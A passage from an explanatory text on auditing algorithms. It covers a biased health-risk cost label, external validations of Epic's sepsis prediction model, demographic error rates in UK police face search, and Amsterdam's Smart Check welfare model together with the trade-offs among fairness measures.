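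That figure is a benchmark for a selection with no racial gap in health at the cut-off. The swaps used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a hospital cannot know when it selects patients. Many people, including Ragnedda and Ruiu, have misread the figure as the effect of replacing the cost label.

To test the effect of the label separately, the researchers trained three models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

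| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's spending than the group selected using cost, which matters if the programme's main aim is to save money.

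Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen the same number at random from each score band, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

When the researchers contacted the maker, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Using a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, with the same inputs and training process, cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper was published, the researchers and the maker were still working on a version for customers.

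None of these labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Hospitals assume that the neediest patients gain the most, but some people may be too ill for an extra nurse to make much difference. Measuring the gain would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

### Epic's sepsis alert at Michigan Medicine

Sepsis plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, the country's leading supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that gives every patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version on more than 400,000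 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis prediction model by the time Andrew Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). An external validation tests a model on people and places whose data were not used to build it. The team used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

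Michigan Medicine had set its threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The published counts give this confusion matrix:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 843 involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. A clinician who checked each patient once would have to check about eight patients to find one true case, and responding to every repeated alert would take far more work.

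Many of the 843 patients were also already receiving treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to check 38 alerted patients to find one they might otherwise have treated late.

The Michigan team's results differed from Epic's largely because the two defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition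 of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

Epic disputed the study's conclusions. It told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients if the hospital had used it in real time. It also objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before deployment and had picked a threshold low enough to flag many patients. It told Healthcare IT News, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. It rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that customers could see the full formula.

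The reply about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than 67% of cases. The area under the curve would have stayed at 0.63.

Michigan's result was not unusual. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the model's first version, covering 11 sites, and found an average area under the curve of 0.65. Across the nine hospitals in one of those studies, the area ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

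### Predictions made after the doctor has acted

An alert is useful only if it comes before staff have noticed the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version again on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine and varied which predictions they counted. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. (A blood culture looks for bacteria, and lactate tends to rise when organs are short of oxygen.)

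| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered any of the four | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The impressive-looking figures in the top row include scores from after the patient already had sepsis. In the bottom row, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance would. At 5% precision, staff would have to check 20 patients to find one case.

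Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at 1 p.m., suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into the electronic record, and at 1.15 the model's score rises sharply because patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis. At 2 p.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A validation that counts every prediction before 2 p.m. would treat the score as 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when it rose. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. Image classifiers can rely on similar shortcuts, as the skin-cancer case will show.

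The first version was exposed to this problem because its inputs included antibiotics. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, told the university's news service that some of the data probably encode clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally" (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024)). In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of the four before the patient met the criteria, so the problem could arise often.

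Leakage probably does not account for the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier predictions are harder because the record contains less information. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its area also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests the harder task could explain more than half of the drop in Epic's model, and reliance on doctors' orders is a plausible reason for the rest.

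Epic answered that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Three years earlier, Epic (2021) had publicised an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. A model with poor accuracy can still produce such results, because even an alert that is often wrong can speed up treatment if it makes a busy team look again at the right patient.

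In one before-and-after study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% once an alert based on the model was in place. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more alert to sepsis and diagnosed milder cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would fall even if the alert prevented no deaths.

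### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The new version replaced the fixed formula with an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital can retrain on its own patients. It also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that Epic said had not existed when it developed the first model (Becker's Hospital Review).

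The 2021 figures therefore do not describe the current product, but they still matter to many hospitals. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still on version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) cite these numbers in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the largest test of the new version so far, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it without retraining at three hospitals in the Boston area. Dutta and colleagues tested a retrained copy at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in New England.

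| Test | Version | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Precision | Patients to check per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% | 8 |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 2, retrained | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set in advance) | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, retrained | 0.89 | 82% | 11% | 9 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, as supplied | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% | 7 |

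Version 2 finds far more of the cases, but staff still have to check between four and nine patients for each one. Comparing rows in the table exaggerates the improvement, because the newer studies use a different definition of sepsis and include many emergency visits that end without admission. Wong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running both versions on the same patients. Version 1 scored 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 scored higher at every site. A 2025 study in the emergency department of a hospital that serves many poor patients found a similar difference, with version 2 scoring 0.90 and version 1 scoring 0.77.

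Version 2's performance also drops less than version 1's when researchers count only predictions made before clinicians act. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the area fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they stopped counting at the order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but the area fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate test. In the earlier Michigan data, lactate was the most common first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, so version 2 may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

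### Why the new figures still flatter the model

The area under the curve is higher when many of the patients are easy to rank as low risk, such as those with a sprained ankle. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the area was 0.75.

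Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest means that the model caught about 42% of all cases.

Measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions, which identified between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, and the area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Sepsis-3 depends on what doctors do, because it requires a culture and antibiotics as evidence of a suspected infection. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is recorded as not having sepsis, so an alert about that patient counts as a false alarm.

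Sepsis-3 may also date the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the definition's onset time. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the typical alert came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before onset, depending on the site, so at some hospitals alerts may arrive after a good doctor would have begun treatment. However, the surveyed clinicians were reading selected cases at leisure, which probably made sepsis easier to spot than on a ward.

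The largest discrepancy comes from how researchers count predictions. Most of the studies reduce each hospital stay to its highest score. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Their results therefore left out any false alarm raised two days before a patient developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off false alarms, because half of them left within five hours.

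The team then tested the score hour by hour on the same stays, checking whether each patient's highest score from the previous two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The area fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires, to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the area fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts.

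Analyses of individual predictions at the other hospitals gave better results, with areas of 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham and 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours at the four health systems. Those hospitals had retrained the model on their own patients' data, which may explain part of the difference, but the teams also calculated the area in different ways.

### How hospitals test such tools locally

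Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. The hospitals in the recent studies were more careful. Mass General Brigham tested the model before deciding whether to use it at all:

1. It retrained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from the first five months of 2023.
2. It ran the model silently from March to August 2024. The system stored a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, but clinicians never saw them.
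3. It compared the scores with what happened to the patients, under each definition of sepsis, and reviewed 35 records by hand to check that its software was identifying cases correctly.
4. It broke down the results by sex, race, type of hospital and type of visit, and looked for drift from week to week.
5. It worked out how many alerts different thresholds would produce. The best balance was a score of 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

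A hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37.

The silent period matters because live alerts change the records that auditors later use. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which makes the alert look correct. But if early treatment prevents organ failure, the patient never meets the definition, and a helpful alert looks like a false alarm. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied already depended on version 1 for patient care, so they could not switch off alerts for a test. They replaced version 1 with version 2, kept calculating version 1 scores in the background, and checked that the rate of recorded sepsis had not changed.

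Nobody acts on the alerts in a silent test, so it cannot show whether they would help patients. A hospital could find out by showing staff the alerts for a randomly chosen half of its patients and comparing how quickly patients in each half get antibiotics and how many in each half survive.

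## Face search by UK police and its errors across groups and images

Police often never learn who was in a photograph, so auditors test face search software on pictures of volunteers whose identity they know. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that British police use to search custody photographs in this way, and the government published the results in December 2025. In November 2026, police inspectors reported on how officers use the same kind of search in real investigations.

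### How a retrospective search works

In a retrospective face search, police try to identify someone in an existing image, such as a CCTV still, a doorbell recording or a picture from social media. UK forces can search the Police National Database, which pools records from forces across the country. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL test, the database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain someone, and forces run about 25,000 face searches a month. A search has five steps:

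1. An officer submits the image of the unknown person, known as the probe.
2. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for any two pictures of the same person.
3. It compares this template with those of all the photographs in the gallery (here, the custody photographs) and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It discards photographs that score below a threshold, if police have set one, and ranks the rest by score to make a candidate list.
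5. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe by eye. If the operator thinks one of them is the same person, an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence.

The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one candidate above the threshold. Any such candidate is the wrong person, so someone whose custody photograph is on file may become a suspect because they look like a stranger on CCTV.

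False matches become more likely as the gallery grows, because each extra photograph is another chance of a lookalike. If *p* is the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and the gallery holds *N* photographs, then

false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in ten million, the false positive rate is 1.8% for a gallery of 180,000 photographs, 9.5% for a million and 85% for 19 million. The formula treats comparisons as independent, but some people have many lookalikes and some appear in the gallery several times. Some suppliers also adjust scores for the size of the gallery. The formula is a rough guide, but it shows why a false positive rate measured on a small gallery may greatly understate the rate for a large one at the same threshold.

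### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru drew wide attention to uneven errors in face analysis with *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products got the sex wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had narrowed the gap. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from finding them in a gallery of photographs, so error rates for one do not carry over to the other, although people often cite the study as evidence about face recognition.

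In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported tests of 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs from US government files. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and were generally higher for women than for men. For many algorithms they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, though several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. False negative rates varied much less. The most accurate algorithms tended to have smaller gaps between groups, and a few search algorithms had no measurable gap in false positives.

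NIST now tests new algorithms continuously, and large differences remain. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the top-performing system as of March 2025. The system's false positives were 358 times more common for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. That ratio compares two extreme groups and can be huge even when both rates are low, so it is a poor guide to how often a search would go wrong.

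### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID on photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The laboratory tested version 5.5 because the Police National Database uses it. The photographs, which the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 for an earlier test, included custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies.

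Most of these photographs were less controlled than a custody portrait. Lighting and backgrounds varied, and volunteers could wear hats or sunglasses. But every face was in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, far more than in many CCTV stills.

The gallery contained about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men. NPL ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own portrait in the gallery and 3,914 with it left out. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the results were:

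| Threshold | Right person returned | Right person missed | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The averages hide large differences between groups. The last three columns give false positive identification rates.

| Group | Volunteers | Right person returned at 0.90 | At 0.85 | At 0.80 | At 0.70 |
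|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 90.1% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 51 | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 53 | 96.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 99.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| White women | 82 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 86 | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, 9.9% of searches for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned at least one wrong person. This is a percentage of those searches only, not of all Black women or of the matches police receive.

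The share of matches that are wrong depends on how often the person sought is in the gallery, as precision depended on the base rate in the loan example. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women, 100 of whom are in the gallery. The software correctly matches about 99 of those 100 and returns only wrong candidates in about 89 of the other 900 searches. Nearly half of the searches that produce a match therefore point only to the wrong people. At the error rates for White women, that share would be about 1%. If half of the women were in the gallery, the share for Black women would fall to about 9%.

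The 9.9% is also imprecise. NPL gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 5% to 15%. Each volunteer supplied several photographs, and if a woman resembles someone in the gallery, every photograph of her may produce a false match. The precision therefore depends more on the number of women, 60, than on the hundreds of searches. The rate for all White volunteers was 0.04%, with a standard error equal to the rate, as would happen if all the false matches came from one volunteer. The data strongly support a large gap between Black and White women, but the ratio of about 100 to 1 is uncertain.

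The false positive rate also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2% for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

NPL measured these differences by running searches and recording the scores, but this method cannot explain why they occur. The gallery contained equal numbers of each group, so the higher number of false matches for Black women cannot be due to there being more of them in the gallery. Finding the cause would require access to Cognitec's model and training data. Cognitec told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias. The current version was 5.9.

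### Who would appear on the candidate lists

Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so the candidate lists also depend on whom police search for. NPL recalculated its results as if the mix of people in the probes matched police arrest figures, in which about 1% of people are Black women and 69% are White men. When the person in the probe was not in the gallery, Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked candidates and White men 29% at a threshold of 0.70. With no threshold, the shares were 4% and 47%. A threshold reduces the number of false matches for every group, but a larger share of the remaining ones involve the groups whose members the software most often confuses with each other.

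NPL found that the demographic mix of the probe images could affect the candidate lists more than the algorithm's bias did. When the probes contained equal numbers from each group, Black women made up 37% of the top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. A force that searches disproportionately for young Black suspects will therefore produce more false matches for young Black people, even if the algorithm's error rate is the same for every group.

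The real gallery also differs from the test gallery. If its 19 million photographs had the same demographic mix as the arrest figures, about 190,000 would show Black women, six times as many as in the test, and about 13 million would show White men, more than 400 times as many. At any given threshold, false matches would probably be more common for every group than NPL measured, while the relative gap between Black women and White men would be smaller.

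### The threshold police chose

In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match. It also lost about seven in every 100 correct matches, and the loss was uneven, since at 0.90 the software missed 17% of the Black men in the gallery. Police may visit an innocent person because of a false match, and a missed match may leave a crime unsolved.

Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* drew on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK. The council raised the threshold after NPL's early findings in 2024. According to the documents, this reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the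 following month.

A fall from 56% to 14% is much steeper than anything in NPL's results for correct matches. The higher threshold may have removed many good leads, because blurred or angled images may score lower even when the match is right. Or many of the lost matches may have been false ones that the threshold was meant to remove. Police could have checked by following up a sample of the lost matches, but the published figures do not separate good leads from bad ones. Pete Fussey, who independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept the bias.

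The Home Office has not published the threshold police now use. It says that at "the operational setting used by police" the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches. In NPL's table, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The "limited set of circumstances" in which the Home Office said the bias occurs therefore probably includes normal use.

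The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the problem only in late November 2025. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### What inspectors found in real use

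NPL tested only the algorithm and excluded the operators' checks, which the Home Office relies on to catch false matches. The Home Office says that every search result is intelligence rather than evidence, and that officers always look for corroboration before they act. It asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine what happens in practice.

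Police ran 291,341 retrospective face searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that officers sometimes submitted unsuitable probe images, and that investigators sometimes treated a match as evidence without enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. They had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which puts people who should not be in the gallery at risk of a false match.

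These failings affect the error rate in ways that NPL's figures do not measure. By NPL's measurements, at a threshold of 0.80, 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the gallery would return a wrong candidate. If operators rejected 95% of those candidates, about five would reach an investigator. If they rejected half, about 50 would. An investigator who insisted on independent evidence might still clear all of them, while one who trusted the software might arrest several. Poor probe images would also change the figure of 99, because NPL tested only sharp, well-framed faces.

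The 74% figure also doesn't show how often the software was right. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, from March 2025, found that almost 98% of searches produced no match or intelligence lead. The two figures come from different forces and periods and may count different things. A candidate list shows only that at least one image scored above the threshold, while a lead requires an officer to find the match convincing.

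Russell Webster, who writes a blog on crime policy, reports that retrospective face search contributed to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. One case does not show how common such arrests are. To estimate that, an auditor would need to follow a random sample of searches from the probe image to the end of the investigation and record what the operator decided, what other evidence officers found and whether police had identified the right person. Missing records make this impossible for many past searches. A force could also test its operators by adding searches with known answers to their normal work, without telling them which ones.

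The ICO's audits of police forces found similar weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that forces complied better with data protection rules in live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, than in retrospective searches. The ICO asked for clearer records and for checks on accuracy, bias and where images came from.

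### The replacement algorithm and the new safeguards

After NPL's findings, police reissued their training and guidance to operators, and the Home Office bought a new algorithm. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports NPL's test of an algorithm from Idemia, a French company, for a planned national face matching service. The Home Office concluded in December 2025 that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance".

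By November 2026 the Home Office was making a stronger claim, calling the new retrospective algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Finding no statistically significant difference does not prove that there is none, especially if each group contains only a few dozen people. In the Cognitec test, the differences in false positives at 0.85 were also not statistically significant, even though the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women.

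The threshold police choose will matter as much as the algorithm. The old software already had a threshold at which NPL recorded no false matches, but police went back to a lower one because they wanted more leads. If the new algorithm distinguishes faces better, forces will have less reason to lower the threshold, but only a test on real probe images would show how many leads they would lose at the fairer threshold. The Home Office had planned an operational test for early 2026. It now expects forces to be able to adopt the algorithm from 2027.

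On 4 November 2026 the government also announced plans for new laws. It plans to require rigorous independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race, and to write a legal code of practice that all forces must follow. A new watchdog would be able to seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using a technology. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office calls the proposals high-level and says the watchdog would set standards, monitor compliance and enforce the rules. Monitoring matters because testing the algorithm would not have revealed the missing records or that investigators relied too heavily on a match.

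## Amsterdam's attempt to make a welfare check err equally

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because the national government resigned in 2021 after authorities using an algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam set out to test its model for bias before relying on it, and to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

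### How Smart Check worked

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, citing figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people for investigation and be correct about a larger share of them.

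The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

log(score / (1 − score)) = constant + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅).

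Models of this type score an applicant by adding up a contribution from each feature, and many also add terms for pairs of features. Staff can therefore see how much having four addresses, for example, raised an applicant's score. This explanation is faithful because it shows the model's actual calculation, but it doesn't justify treating people with four addresses with more suspicion.

Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer would then check whether the flag was justified, another would investigate, and a third employee would decide on the benefit.

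The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether city staff had judged the case "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this judgement was subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

### An audit that the city ran for the journalists

The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data in January 2023. The city shared its code and several versions of the model, but European data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote their own tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals. The journalists write in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to their knowledge, this arrangement was a first.

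The totals were confusion matrices for eight characteristics: gender, three age limits, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. They covered three sets of data and the model before and after the city tried to correct its bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the analysis and its limits.

The journalists could not confirm that the totals were genuine. They saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports, some of which were never public. But the city could not reproduce its split between training and test cases. Its new figures for the corrected model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall findings stayed the same.

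Totals also leave out anything the auditor did not ask about. Separate tables for gender and nationality cannot show the error rate for migrant women, or whether an official labelled a particular case fairly. A secure enclave could have proved which code the city ran on which file, but not that the file was complete or that its labels were right.

### The first model's errors

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

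| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The model was far more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate than a Dutch applicant in the same position. Yet its flags were wrong more often when the applicant was Dutch.

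Both can be true because the two groups have different base rates, or shares of applicants who should be flagged. Wrongly flagged people make up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who should not be flagged. People who should not be flagged are therefore 17.68 / 43.88, or about 40%, of the group, so the base rate is about 60%. The same calculation gives about 47% for Dutch applicants.

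Both base rates are far above the 7% of people whom caseworkers normally flagged. They resemble the rate in the training data, in which officials had already picked out suspicious cases, so they are a poor guide to how many ordinary applicants make mistakes.

They also depend on the officials' judgement. Suppose officials had wrongly labelled one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants whom the model appeared to flag correctly. The actual false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would then be 40%, and the one measure that favoured them would show no difference between the groups.

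### Why the measures cannot all be equal

For any group with base rate *p*, false positive rate FPR and false discovery rate FDR,

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × sensitivity.

The first model's sensitivity was about 59% for non-Dutch applicants and 44% for Dutch ones. The equation gives 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44%, for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26%, for Dutch applicants.

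When two groups have different base rates but the same false discovery rate and sensitivity, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ. If they have the same false positive rate and sensitivity instead, their false discovery rates differ, as in the loan example. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes.

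Any two of these rates can still be equal across the two groups. But if the false positive and false discovery rates were equal, the model would have to catch a much smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants whose cases deserved investigation than of the Dutch ones, for example 45% compared with 75%.

The dispute over the COMPAS reoffending score made this conflict famous in 2016. ProPublica followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those with no new arrest within two years, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that the ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Among people rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

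Both sets of figures were right. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again, so the equation applied. Alexandra Chouldechova published the equation in response to the dispute. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem. If a score is calibrated in both groups, its average among reoffenders and its average among non-reoffenders cannot both be equal across the groups unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

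The theorems don't determine which measure should come first. Northpointe's measure matters to a judge deciding what a high score means, while ProPublica's matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know how likely they are to get a high score anyway. Arrest is also an imperfect label for reoffending, since police do not catch every offender and may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

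### The measure Amsterdam chose

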